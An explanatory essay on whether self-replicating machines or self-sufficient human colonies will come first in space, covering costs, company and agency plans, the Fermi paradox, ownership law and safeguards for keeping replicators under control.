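David Jensen, a retired engineer, has described how machines could prepare a home for people. In *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations*, one rocket delivers a base station, four robots called spiders and several thousand circuit boards to an asteroid. The spiders build more spiders, using the boards for their electronics and asteroid material for their frames and legs. They also make simpler machines for repetitive jobs.

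In Jensen's simulation, the four spiders become 3,000, with over 23,500 other pieces of equipment. After 12 years they have turned the asteroid into a rotating frame nearly 5 kilometres across, with room for more than 700,000 people. The station's spin imitates gravity, and a thick shell, filled with loose rock, blocks radiation.

The robots, called spiders, would leave the station unfinished. The first people to arrive would add the air, power, heating and light, using metals and frozen gases the spiders had stored. The spiders also couldn't multiply beyond their supply of circuit boards. Machines would therefore come before people, but they wouldn't be replicators that work unattended and make all their own parts. The 12-year schedule comes from a simulation, and nobody has built a spider that can make another spider's frame.

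#### Workers who stay on Earth

People can also remotely handle the tasks a factory can't automate, as operators on Earth would in the early stages of the lunar industry proposed by Metzger and colleagues. They could supply judgement and improvisation without the factory having to grow food for them.

This removes much of a colony's advantage on the Moon. On Mars, where the signal delay is much longer, people on site would be far more useful. Machines are therefore more likely to come first on the Moon than on Mars.

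Some authors expect replicators fairly soon. The title of a 2022 paper by Ellery calls self-replicating probes "imminent". Robert Walker, writing for Science 2.0, thinks a machine that can copy itself only in favourable places, such as metal-rich asteroids, may be a few decades away. His prediction depends on future printers being able to make computer chips from simple materials, the step with the least progress so far.

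### The view that people will never live off Earth

The physicist Tom Murphy thinks people are extremely unlikely ever to live in space. In November 2025, Murphy estimated on the blog Do the Math that people had demonstrated perhaps 0.1 per cent of what living there would take. Murphy would be somewhat more impressed by a colony that supported itself for decades on Mount Everest or 10 metres under the sea, where conditions are far easier than in space.

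Murphy argued that far more things are possible than there is time for, in reply to an astrophysicist who believed that everything the laws of nature allow will eventually happen. An ordinary digital camera could in principle produce about 10^21,700,000 different pictures, and almost none of them will ever exist.

This is a good answer to the astrophysicist, but a weak argument against colonies. People are working towards colonies, unlike pictures of random dots. The figure of 0.1 per cent is also an impression, not based on a list of requirements. Murphy's test is more useful. People have lived in Antarctic research stations all year round since the 1950s, and the stations still depend on shipments. But nobody has had much reason to make them self-sufficient, because the shipments are affordable.

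Murphy doesn't discuss replicators, but the same caution applies to them. Von Neumann proved that self-replication is possible, though this doesn't mean anyone will finish the engineering or pay for it.

In his review, Beckstead found no book or academic paper arguing that settling other stars is impossible. He thought sceptics' tendency not to write books on the subject could only partly explain this, while Murphy believes that enthusiasts are more vocal. Beckstead also cites a 2014 report in which the US National Research Council concluded that nobody can say whether a settlement could outlive human life on Earth until people try.

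### What companies and space agencies had planned and done by late 2026

#### SpaceX's lunar factories

On 4 August 2026, Elon Musk told SpaceX's investors that the company would build factories on the Moon with the help of robots, but he gave no details about the robots. Wall (2026, *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*) reports that the factories would make AI satellites, including their solar panels and radiators. An electromagnetic launcher on the Moon would then fire the satellites into space.

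SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon, and Musk said this would happen "faster than you think". Kovac (2026) points out in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* that Musk's predictions about timing don't always hold up. The plan as described also falls short of self-replication, because a satellite factory isn't a replicator unless it can also build copies of itself.

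#### Optimus as a von Neumann machine

In February 2026, Musk claimed that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, would be the first "Von Neumann machine", or self-replicating machine. In June, he added that many of these robots "combined with solar panels" would be the first von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that copies itself at its destination (both reported in The News International, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft 'Von Neumann probe'*, 2026).

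A robot that could do any manual job would solve the problem of labour, because it could run mines and workshops as people do. But a "legion" of such robots with solar panels would also need refineries, machine tools and a source of chips to make more robots and panels.

#### Lunar bases

NASA plans to complete a permanent lunar base with a nuclear reactor by 2032, according to Kovac. China aims to land people on the Moon by 2030 and to build a research station there with Russia and other partners in the 2030s. The European Space Agency is developing a robotic lander to carry cargo to the Moon. All of these plans are for outposts or their supplies.

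| Organisation | Stated plan | Relevant hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Robot-built satellite factories on the Moon | Starship, a reusable rocket awaiting its 14th test flight in August 2026 |
| Tesla | Robots that can reproduce | Optimus robots, which cannot make copies of themselves |
| NASA | Permanent lunar base by 2032 | Oxygen made from the air on Mars, and tests with imitation lunar soil on Earth |
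| China | Crewed landing by 2030, then a research station | Robotic landers that have returned lunar soil to Earth |

Starship is the most important hardware in the table for either a colony or a replicator, because both need cheap transport. On its most recent flight before August 2026, it released 20 communications satellites and came down in the sea, where a fire briefly broke out. None of the hardware in the table makes its own replacement parts in space.

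### What could change the order

#### Cheaper launches

Cheap transport would help a colony more than it would help a compact replicator. Metzger and colleagues' figures imply a launch cost of about $6,000 per kilogram landed on the Moon. Suppose each settler needs 10 tonnes of housing, equipment and supplies, a modest amount compared with the International Space Station's 60 tonnes per person. The table compares the cost for settlers with the cost of the faster version of Metzger's robotic industry.

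| Shipment | Mass landed (tonnes) | Launch cost now assumed | If launches cost a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic industry | 41 | $246 million | $25 million |
| 110 settlers | 1,100 | $6.6 billion | $660 million |
| 200,000 settlers | 2 million | $12 trillion | $1.2 trillion |

A space agency can already afford to launch the robotic industry, so the delay comes from the machinery itself. A colony of 200,000 people would need much cheaper launches. Musk expects Starship to eventually carry over a million tons a year to orbit, far more than can be launched today. If landing one kilogram on the Moon takes four kilograms in orbit, that capacity could deliver about 25,000 settlers a year with their equipment, or 200,000 in eight years.

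#### Reasons to pay

A factory can earn money before it can copy itself. SpaceX hopes to sell the services of its satellites, although its space business lost $542 million in its first quarter as a public company. A colony would have to support its people from the first day, and Stross doubts that investors would wait the decades or centuries a colony might take to pay off.

People may have other reasons to go, such as exploring or helping humanity survive a disaster on Earth. Only a self-sufficient human settlement could guarantee that survival. According to The Space Review, survival is a strong argument for eventual colonies but a questionable one for likely near-term missions, which would still depend on Earth. Colonies are therefore more likely to come first if governments or wealthy supporters pay for them over several decades without expecting a profit.

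#### Faster AI, slower hands

If robots learn to do most repairs within the next 20 years, a replicator will probably come before a self-sufficient colony. Even with cheap launches, a colony would need time to move thousands of people, build their industry and find out whether their children grow up healthy. The same robots would also make it easier to build homes before anyone arrived.

Human colonies are more likely to come first if AI becomes good at thinking long before robots become good at manual work. An AI could act as a doctor, engineer and teacher, and talk settlers through jobs they had never done. A small population could then cover many more trades. The need to cover so many trades is one of the main reasons Stross's population estimates are so high. But robots would have to lag behind for decades, because a colony takes that long to build.

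#### Settlements of people and machines

The most plausible early colony is a mixed one, in which robots do the routine work and people do the rest. Suppose a settlement's industry would take 200,000 people to run without robots. In Binder's breakdown of a modern economy, maintenance and repair make up about 6 per cent of all work. If machines did everything else, the settlement would need about 12,000 people. If machines did 99 per cent of all the work, it would need 2,000. The real figures would be somewhat higher, because robots need repairs too.

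A settlement of a few thousand people could become self-sufficient while its machines still needed people to run them. Colonies would then come first, although robots would be doing nearly all the work. As the robots improved, they could take over the remaining jobs one by one, and the settlement's industry might become able to replicate itself unattended, even though nobody designed it to.

People can repair a pump or realign a lathe, but they can't make a modern chip by hand. A mixed settlement that relied on imported chips would still depend on Earth, however many people lived there. To end that dependence, it would have to build a chip factory or learn to run its air, power and machines with much simpler electronics.

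## How replicators would change the settlement of space

A colony has to ship most of its equipment from Earth until its own industry is large enough to replace it. The owner of a replicator would have to ship only the seed.

Suppose a 100-tonne seed on the Moon can make every part of itself, and the total mass of machines doubles every year. After 20 years the machines would weigh 100 × 2²⁰ tonnes, or about 105 million tonnes. At $6,000 per kilogram, the launch cost implied by Metzger and colleagues' figures, landing that mass from Earth would cost about $630 trillion, compared with $600 million for the seed.

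Launch mass would then no longer limit what people could build, but soil and power still would. NASA's 1980 team estimated that each kilogram of machine would take 45 kilograms of soil, so the factories would have to dig a pit 24 kilometres on each side and 5 metres deep. At the 1980 design's nominal 1.7 megawatts per 100 tonnes, the factories would use about 1.8 terawatts, roughly half the world's average electricity generation.

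The result depends heavily on closure and doubling time. If 4 per cent of each copy had to come from Earth, launching the imports would cost $25 trillion. If doubling took two years instead of one, the industry would weigh about 100,000 tonnes after 20 years, a thousandth as much.

### Ellery's business case

Investors value future income less than present income. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, which Ellery gives as the average return on investments over 50 years, $1 million earned in 20 years' time is worth about $150,000 today. The usual way to judge a project is its net present value:

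N = Σ (Bᵢ − Cᵢ) / (1 + r)ⁱ

Here Bᵢ and Cᵢ are the revenue and cost in year i, and r is the discount rate. Space projects tend to do badly by this measure because they cost a lot early and earn money late. Ellery responds that an ordinary factory has a fixed capacity, while a replicator's capacity can grow faster than discounting reduces the value of its output. If capacity doubles each year and the discount rate is 10 per cent, the present value of a year's output rises by 82 per cent annually, as long as prices hold.

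Ellery's 2017 analysis makes several assumptions:

- A prototype takes six years and $12–15 million to develop.
- A version that can fly to the Moon takes another two to three years.
- Each generation takes six months.
- Every machine makes two copies per generation and keeps working.

On these assumptions, Ellery's formula gives about 2 million factories on the Moon after 13 generations, or six and a half years. The formula adds together the populations of all the generations, so it counts surviving factories more than once. Counting each factory once gives 1.6 million, which hardly changes the argument. But if each factory stopped after making two copies, there would be only about 16,000.

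A bigger problem is that more factories wouldn't necessarily bring in more money. If the price halved every time output doubled, revenue would stay the same. The Moon also has few customers, and carrying goods to Earth is expensive. Ellery suggests selling energy instead. The lunar factories would build satellites that beam power to Earth as microwaves.

The schedule had a prototype due by about 2023, but in 2025 Ellery's group was still assembling a weak printed motor by hand. Ellery reported in 2017 that the group couldn't attract investors, so the work may never have had the budget the schedule assumed.

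### Sending replicators to other galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated what it would take to send a replicator to every galaxy a probe could ever reach. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task people do.

The standard replicator in *Eternity in Six Hours* weighs 30 grams, including its AI and arms. Armstrong and Sandberg chose this mass by comparison with living things. A small acorn weighs about a gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns, but a replicator on an asteroid would also need equipment to move about and extract materials. Their upper limit of 500 tonnes comes from the interstellar probe that Freitas designed in 1980. In a 2018 talk, *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, Armstrong said that many people find 30 grams ridiculous, but that it isn't clear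 whether they think it too high or too low.

#### Where the energy comes from

The launches would use energy from a Dyson swarm, a huge number of mirrors and solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. Machines would build it by taking Mercury apart. They would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface, send material into space and turn it into collectors. Power from the collectors would let them mine faster. If each batch took five years to process and put in place, the job would take 31 years, with most of the material leaving in the last four.

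Armstrong says the main assumption is that the collectors can power the making of more collectors. If they can, even an inefficient process grows quickly. But an industry that does this is already self-replicating, so the plan needs a very large replicator before it can launch any small ones.

Electromagnetic launchers would fire the probes, which would carry rockets only for slowing down. The table shows how long the swarm's entire output would take to power all the launches:

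| Braking rocket | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Time with 30-gram replicators | Time with 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

Probes without rockets would rely on the expansion of the universe, which reduces their speed relative to the most distant galaxies.

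The launch time is proportional to the replicator's mass. With fusion rockets, it would be about 460 years for a 20-tonne replicator, the size of Ellery's lunar factory module. Even 11,400 years is short compared with flights that last billions of years, so a heavy replicator wouldn't rule out the plan.

#### How the plan could fail

The rocket equation gives the mass of a probe, m₀, that carries a replicator of mass m₁:

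m₀ / m₁ = exp[(c/u) × artanh(v/c)]

Here v is the speed the probe has to lose, u is the effective exhaust speed and c is the speed of light. For the fusion rocket, u is about 8 per cent of c, and the probe has to weigh about 450,000 times as much as the replicator. A 30-gram replicator therefore needs a probe of about 14 tonnes. Halving the exhaust speed squares the ratio, which raises the probe's mass to 6 million tonnes.

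Sandberg discussed this weakness in an interview with Muehlhauser, *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*. A less efficient engine might lengthen the launch of the small replicators from six hours to 15 years, which would hardly matter. With 500-tonne replicators, a fusion reactor 45 per cent less efficient would lengthen the launch to a billion years.

The small version also needs an engine that nobody has designed. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the probe feeds its engine into the exhaust as it slows down, until only the 30-gram replicator is left, so the last part of the braking would depend on a fusion engine weighing a few grams.

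Dust is another danger. If a probe hit a grain of 1.5 billionths of a gram at 99 per cent of light speed, the collision would release as much energy as a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg would send 40 probes to each galaxy at this speed so that at least one is likely to arrive. Dust can be a few million times denser inside a galaxy than between galaxies, so probes to nearby stars would need shields or lower speeds.

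Sandberg told Muehlhauser that better designs for self-replicating installations with closure of materials would be useful, and called NASA's lunar factory study "ancient by now". Such designs would also give firmer figures for seed masses and replication times. The 500-tonne seed mass comes from an old design and the 30-gram one from an analogy with acorns, and they differ by a factor of nearly 17 million.

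### Tipler's argument that aliens don't exist

If people could spread this easily, aliens could have done so already. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler used self-replicating probes to argue that there are no intelligent aliens, extending an earlier argument by Michael Hart. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) recounts how the paper quickly set off a dispute. Tipler's reasoning runs as follows:

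1. A civilisation that can communicate between stars will have advanced computers, and will eventually build a self-replicating machine about as intelligent as a person.
2. Using rockets like ours, such machines could explore the whole galaxy in less than 300 million years.
3. The galaxy is about 10 billion years old, so earlier civilisations had plenty of time.
4. Nobody has found any of their probes here, so those civilisations never existed.

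The argument requires only one civilisation to send probes, as Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) points out. That civilisation would have to pay only for the first few, and the probes would keep copying themselves even if the civilisation died out.

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that "the absence of evidence is not the evidence of absence" (quoted in Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes*). They also argued that a wise civilisation would never build such probes. According to the summary in *Fermi paradox paper touching on FAI*, they feared that a mutation could lead the probes to destroy their makers or turn all the matter in the galaxy into copies of themselves.

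Tipler's side can fairly object that wisdom would explain why we see no replicators only if every civilisation were equally cautious. Armstrong and Sandberg describe another possibility, in which an early civilisation filled the region with unobtrusive probes that stop anyone else from building replicators. That civilisation's decision alone could then explain why we see nothing.

Sagan and Newman's remark about evidence is stronger, because people haven't looked very hard. Spacecraft have photographed the Moon at a resolution of about half a metre. But according to Ellery, spotting a person-sized object on any of about 10,000 carbon-rich asteroids would require images at 10 centimetres per pixel. Ellery also finds that a well-designed replicator would recycle nearly everything and leave mainly clay, which also forms naturally on asteroids. This weakens Ellery's tentative conclusion that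 the lack of traces shows no probe has come.

The Moon and the asteroids are still here, which rules out replicators that use up everything they find. We can infer little from this about a probe that made a few copies and stopped.

Interstellar replicators may be impossible in practice, perhaps because machines can't survive the journey. Armstrong and Sandberg see no theoretical reason for such a limit, but it would explain why we have seen no alien probes, regardless of how many civilisations existed or what they wanted.

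### Are self-replicating probes imminent?

Ellery's 2022 paper supports Tipler by arguing that humans are about to build these probes and that, if humans are not special, other technological species would have built them too.

The paper relies mainly on the group's printed motors and the small rover steered by a trial network. The group had also melted an aluminium alloy directly onto silicone plastic, a step towards printing both materials together. But the motors still had wound coils and needed some hand assembly, and the group hadn't yet printed the vacuum tubes for its computers.

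Ellery is too optimistic in expecting everything else to follow once a printer can make motors and electronics from local materials. A mining robot and a repair robot may contain the same kinds of motor, but making the motors doesn't solve the problem of how a robot would free a jammed bearing. Nobody has run the refining loops that would supply the printer, and the printer still can't print itself. These results are useful early steps, but they don't justify the word "imminent" if it means within a decade or two.

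Tipler's argument hardly depends on when people build replicators, since even another 10,000 years would be a tiny fraction of the galaxy's age. But it does require them to succeed eventually, and current efforts don't show that they will.

### Two ways settlement could unfold

If self-sufficient colonies come first, settlement will probably be slow and expensive. Launching each settler with 10 tonnes of equipment would cost about $60 million. A colony that grew mainly through immigration would depend for decades on whoever paid for the flights, but the settlers would run the industry and make many of the daily decisions. Rival countries could start their own colonies years later without falling hopelessly behind.

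Such a colony could still spread to other stars. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a ship carrying several couples, a factory and a library would count as a von Neumann probe. It would weigh thousands of tonnes and copy itself only as fast as people can raise children.

If replicators come first, machines could have homes, power and greenhouses ready before anyone arrives. If the launch mass per settler is then 500 kilograms, including luggage and a share of the cabin, the launch cost per settler falls from $60 million to $3 million. The 105 million tonnes of machinery in the earlier example could build 10 tonnes of housing and equipment for each of 10 million people by making its own weight in goods once.

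The settlers would arrive in a place that already had an owner, and the owner could decide who came, what they paid and which rules they lived under, much as in a company town. A colony that had built its own industry would have more bargaining power.

#### How much a head start is worth

Suppose two owners land identical seeds three years apart, and both industries double in size every year. The earlier industry will always be eight times as large as the later one. If both expand until they have divided up all the usable ground, the first owner will hold eight ninths of it.

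NASA's 1980 seed would unfold into a disc 120 metres across, and covering the whole Moon with such discs would take about 32 doublings. Replicators could occupy the best sites much sooner, because only a few peaks near the poles are in sunlight most of the time.

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that even a civilisation with no use for other galaxies might claim them first, to stop anyone else from using their resources against it. Claiming them would take little effort, and waiting would be risky. Each side would also know that its defensive move looked like an attack to others. Countries or companies on the Moon could reason the same way.

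A later seed could overcome a head start by growing faster. If it doubled every nine months instead of every 12, its industry would catch up 12 years after the first landing. The first owner could send improved designs to its older machines, as Ellery suggests, but the rival's design might still be better. If both industries needed imported chips, the chip supplier could slow either of them.

Nobody has worked out how large the first-mover advantage would be. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that better replicator designs would help show whether it is large enough in the solar system to tempt countries into an arms race. He listed as a separate problem whether a galaxy's occupants could keep out someone else's replicators. Armstrong adds that defenders might threaten to destroy their own resources so that an attacker would gain nothing.

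#### Who would own the copies

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory on the Moon or other celestial bodies, including by occupying it. Ellery thinks it also forbids them to appropriate natural resources there, but doubts it will stop lunar mining. In 1976 several countries on the equator claimed the stretches of geostationary orbit above them. The claims failed, and satellite operators kept using the orbit. Since 2015, American law has allowed citizens to own the resources they extract in space, and a few other countries have passed similar laws.

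Under the treaty, being in space also does not change who owns an object, including one "constructed on a celestial body". The owner of a seed would therefore probably own its copies but not the land beneath them. In practice, a working factory could keep others off its site for as long as it ran, especially since countries must consult one another before any activity that might cause harmful interference.

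Patents could extend control further. In *Bowman v. Monsanto*, the US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that a farmer who had bought patented soybeans couldn't use them to grow new generations without permission. Ellery concludes that the owner of the first replicator would keep rights over all its descendants, and calls this "a worrisome prospect". However, the ruling protects the patent holder, who may not own the machine. Patents also generally expire after 20 years, although replicators that doubled in number every year could grow from one machine to about a million in that time.

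### Keeping the copies under control

An owner also has to be able to stop the copying. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve*, Ellery and Eiben recommend using several safeguards at once, in case one fails.

#### Correcting copying errors

Each replicator passes its description on to its copies, so errors can build up over the generations. Ellery and Eiben say that space systems routinely achieve an error rate of one bit in a billion. NASA estimated that the description of its 1980 factory would take 272 billion bits, so at that rate each copy would contain about 272 errors. Most would have no effect or break something, but a few might change how the machine behaves.

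Von Neumann's majority vote works here too. With three stored copies of the description and independent errors, the vote on any one bit has about a 3p² chance of being wrong, where p is the error rate. If p is one in a billion, about one factory in 1.2 million would receive a wrong bit. Ellery and Eiben prefer codes that add check bits, because they need less memory than three full copies. Designers can also put one code inside another to reduce errors further.

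This largely addresses Axel Kowald's prediction, cited by Ellery, that errors would build up in interstellar probes until they stopped working. Duncan Forgan suggested that some probes might instead evolve to prey on others. Ellery replies that the galaxy could be full after 24 generations, which leaves little time for evolution. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs only two or three generations, because each generation launches a huge number of probes directly to their destinations.

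Error correction protects the description but not the rest of the machine. A worn cutter can make a faulty part from perfect instructions. If that part belongs to the circuit that checks for errors, later mistakes may get through. Error correction also preserves any mistakes in the original design.

Ellery and Eiben would also prevent the machines from learning. Engineers would train the control networks in advance and then allow no further changes to them. The machines could receive messages but not send them to one another. These restrictions would make their behaviour more predictable, but repair robots may need to learn because breakdowns vary so much.

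#### Limiting the number of copies

Human cells can divide only about 50 times, partly because the caps on the ends of their chromosomes get shorter with each division. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) proposes limiting replicators with a similar counter. Suppose the first machine's counter starts at 20, and each time a machine copies itself, its counter drops by one and the copy starts at the same lower number. Copying stops when the counters reach zero, by which point there are about a million machines.

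Biology also shows how a limit on copying can fail. In 85 to 90 per cent of human tumours, the cells make an enzyme that rebuilds the caps on their chromosomes, so they can keep dividing. A replicator with a broken counter would likewise leave far more descendants than those with working counters, so a single failure could matter a great deal. *The prospect of von Neumann probes and the implications* (2022) describes a backup that damages the machine's memory once it reaches the limit, but states that further layers of protection remain unexplored.

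#### Withholding parts or instructions

Owners could stop a replicator from multiplying by withholding a material it needs and can't get elsewhere. Ellery and Eiben suggest withholding salt, which the lunar factory needs for its acid and other chemicals. They would also keep tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium in a central store on the Moon. Cutting off either supply would prevent new copies, though existing machines could keep running. The salt method wouldn't work on Mars, where salt is available locally.

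Chips may be a better choice than salt because they are lighter and much harder to make. If each copy needed 10 kilograms of controller boards, a million copies would need 10,000 tonnes, which would cost roughly $60 billion to launch. Launching 87 kilograms of salt per copy would cost over $500 billion. Either way, the owner would give up some of the savings that made a replicator attractive.

Another approach is to leave the description out of the machine and send instructions by radio, as Ralph Merkle has proposed for molecular machines. Copying would stop when the transmissions stopped, and errors couldn't pass from parent to offspring because every machine would use the same master copy. But anyone who took over the transmitter would control all the machines.

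These methods suit the Moon much better than other stars, where a message would take years to arrive and nobody could withhold a part. Ellery considers error correction the only safeguard from the earlier paper with Eiben that is suitable for interstellar probes. Ellery and Eiben also doubt that designers could safely allow a little learning or evolution, and warn that partial control "is more dangerous than no control" because it creates an illusion of safety.

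#### The runaway scenario

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that microscopic replicators might escape, feed on living things and destroy the biosphere, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". In 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe exponential manufacturing* that molecular manufacturing doesn't need machines that can replicate on their own. Fixed factories could do it instead, using prepared materials that don't occur in nature. A runaway replicator would be difficult to build and would serve little purpose, so they didn't expect one to appear by accident. They were more worried that people would use the factories to make weapons.

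This offers less reassurance about replicators in space, because their designers want them to copy themselves using ordinary rock. Their large size and slow copying offer some protection. If a 100-tonne lunar factory kept copying itself against orders, and the number of factories doubled every year, there would be 32 after five years, each more than 100 metres across and easy to see from orbit. People would have time to cut off supplies or send machines to dismantle them. Around another star, the copying could continue for years before anyone on Earth knew about it.
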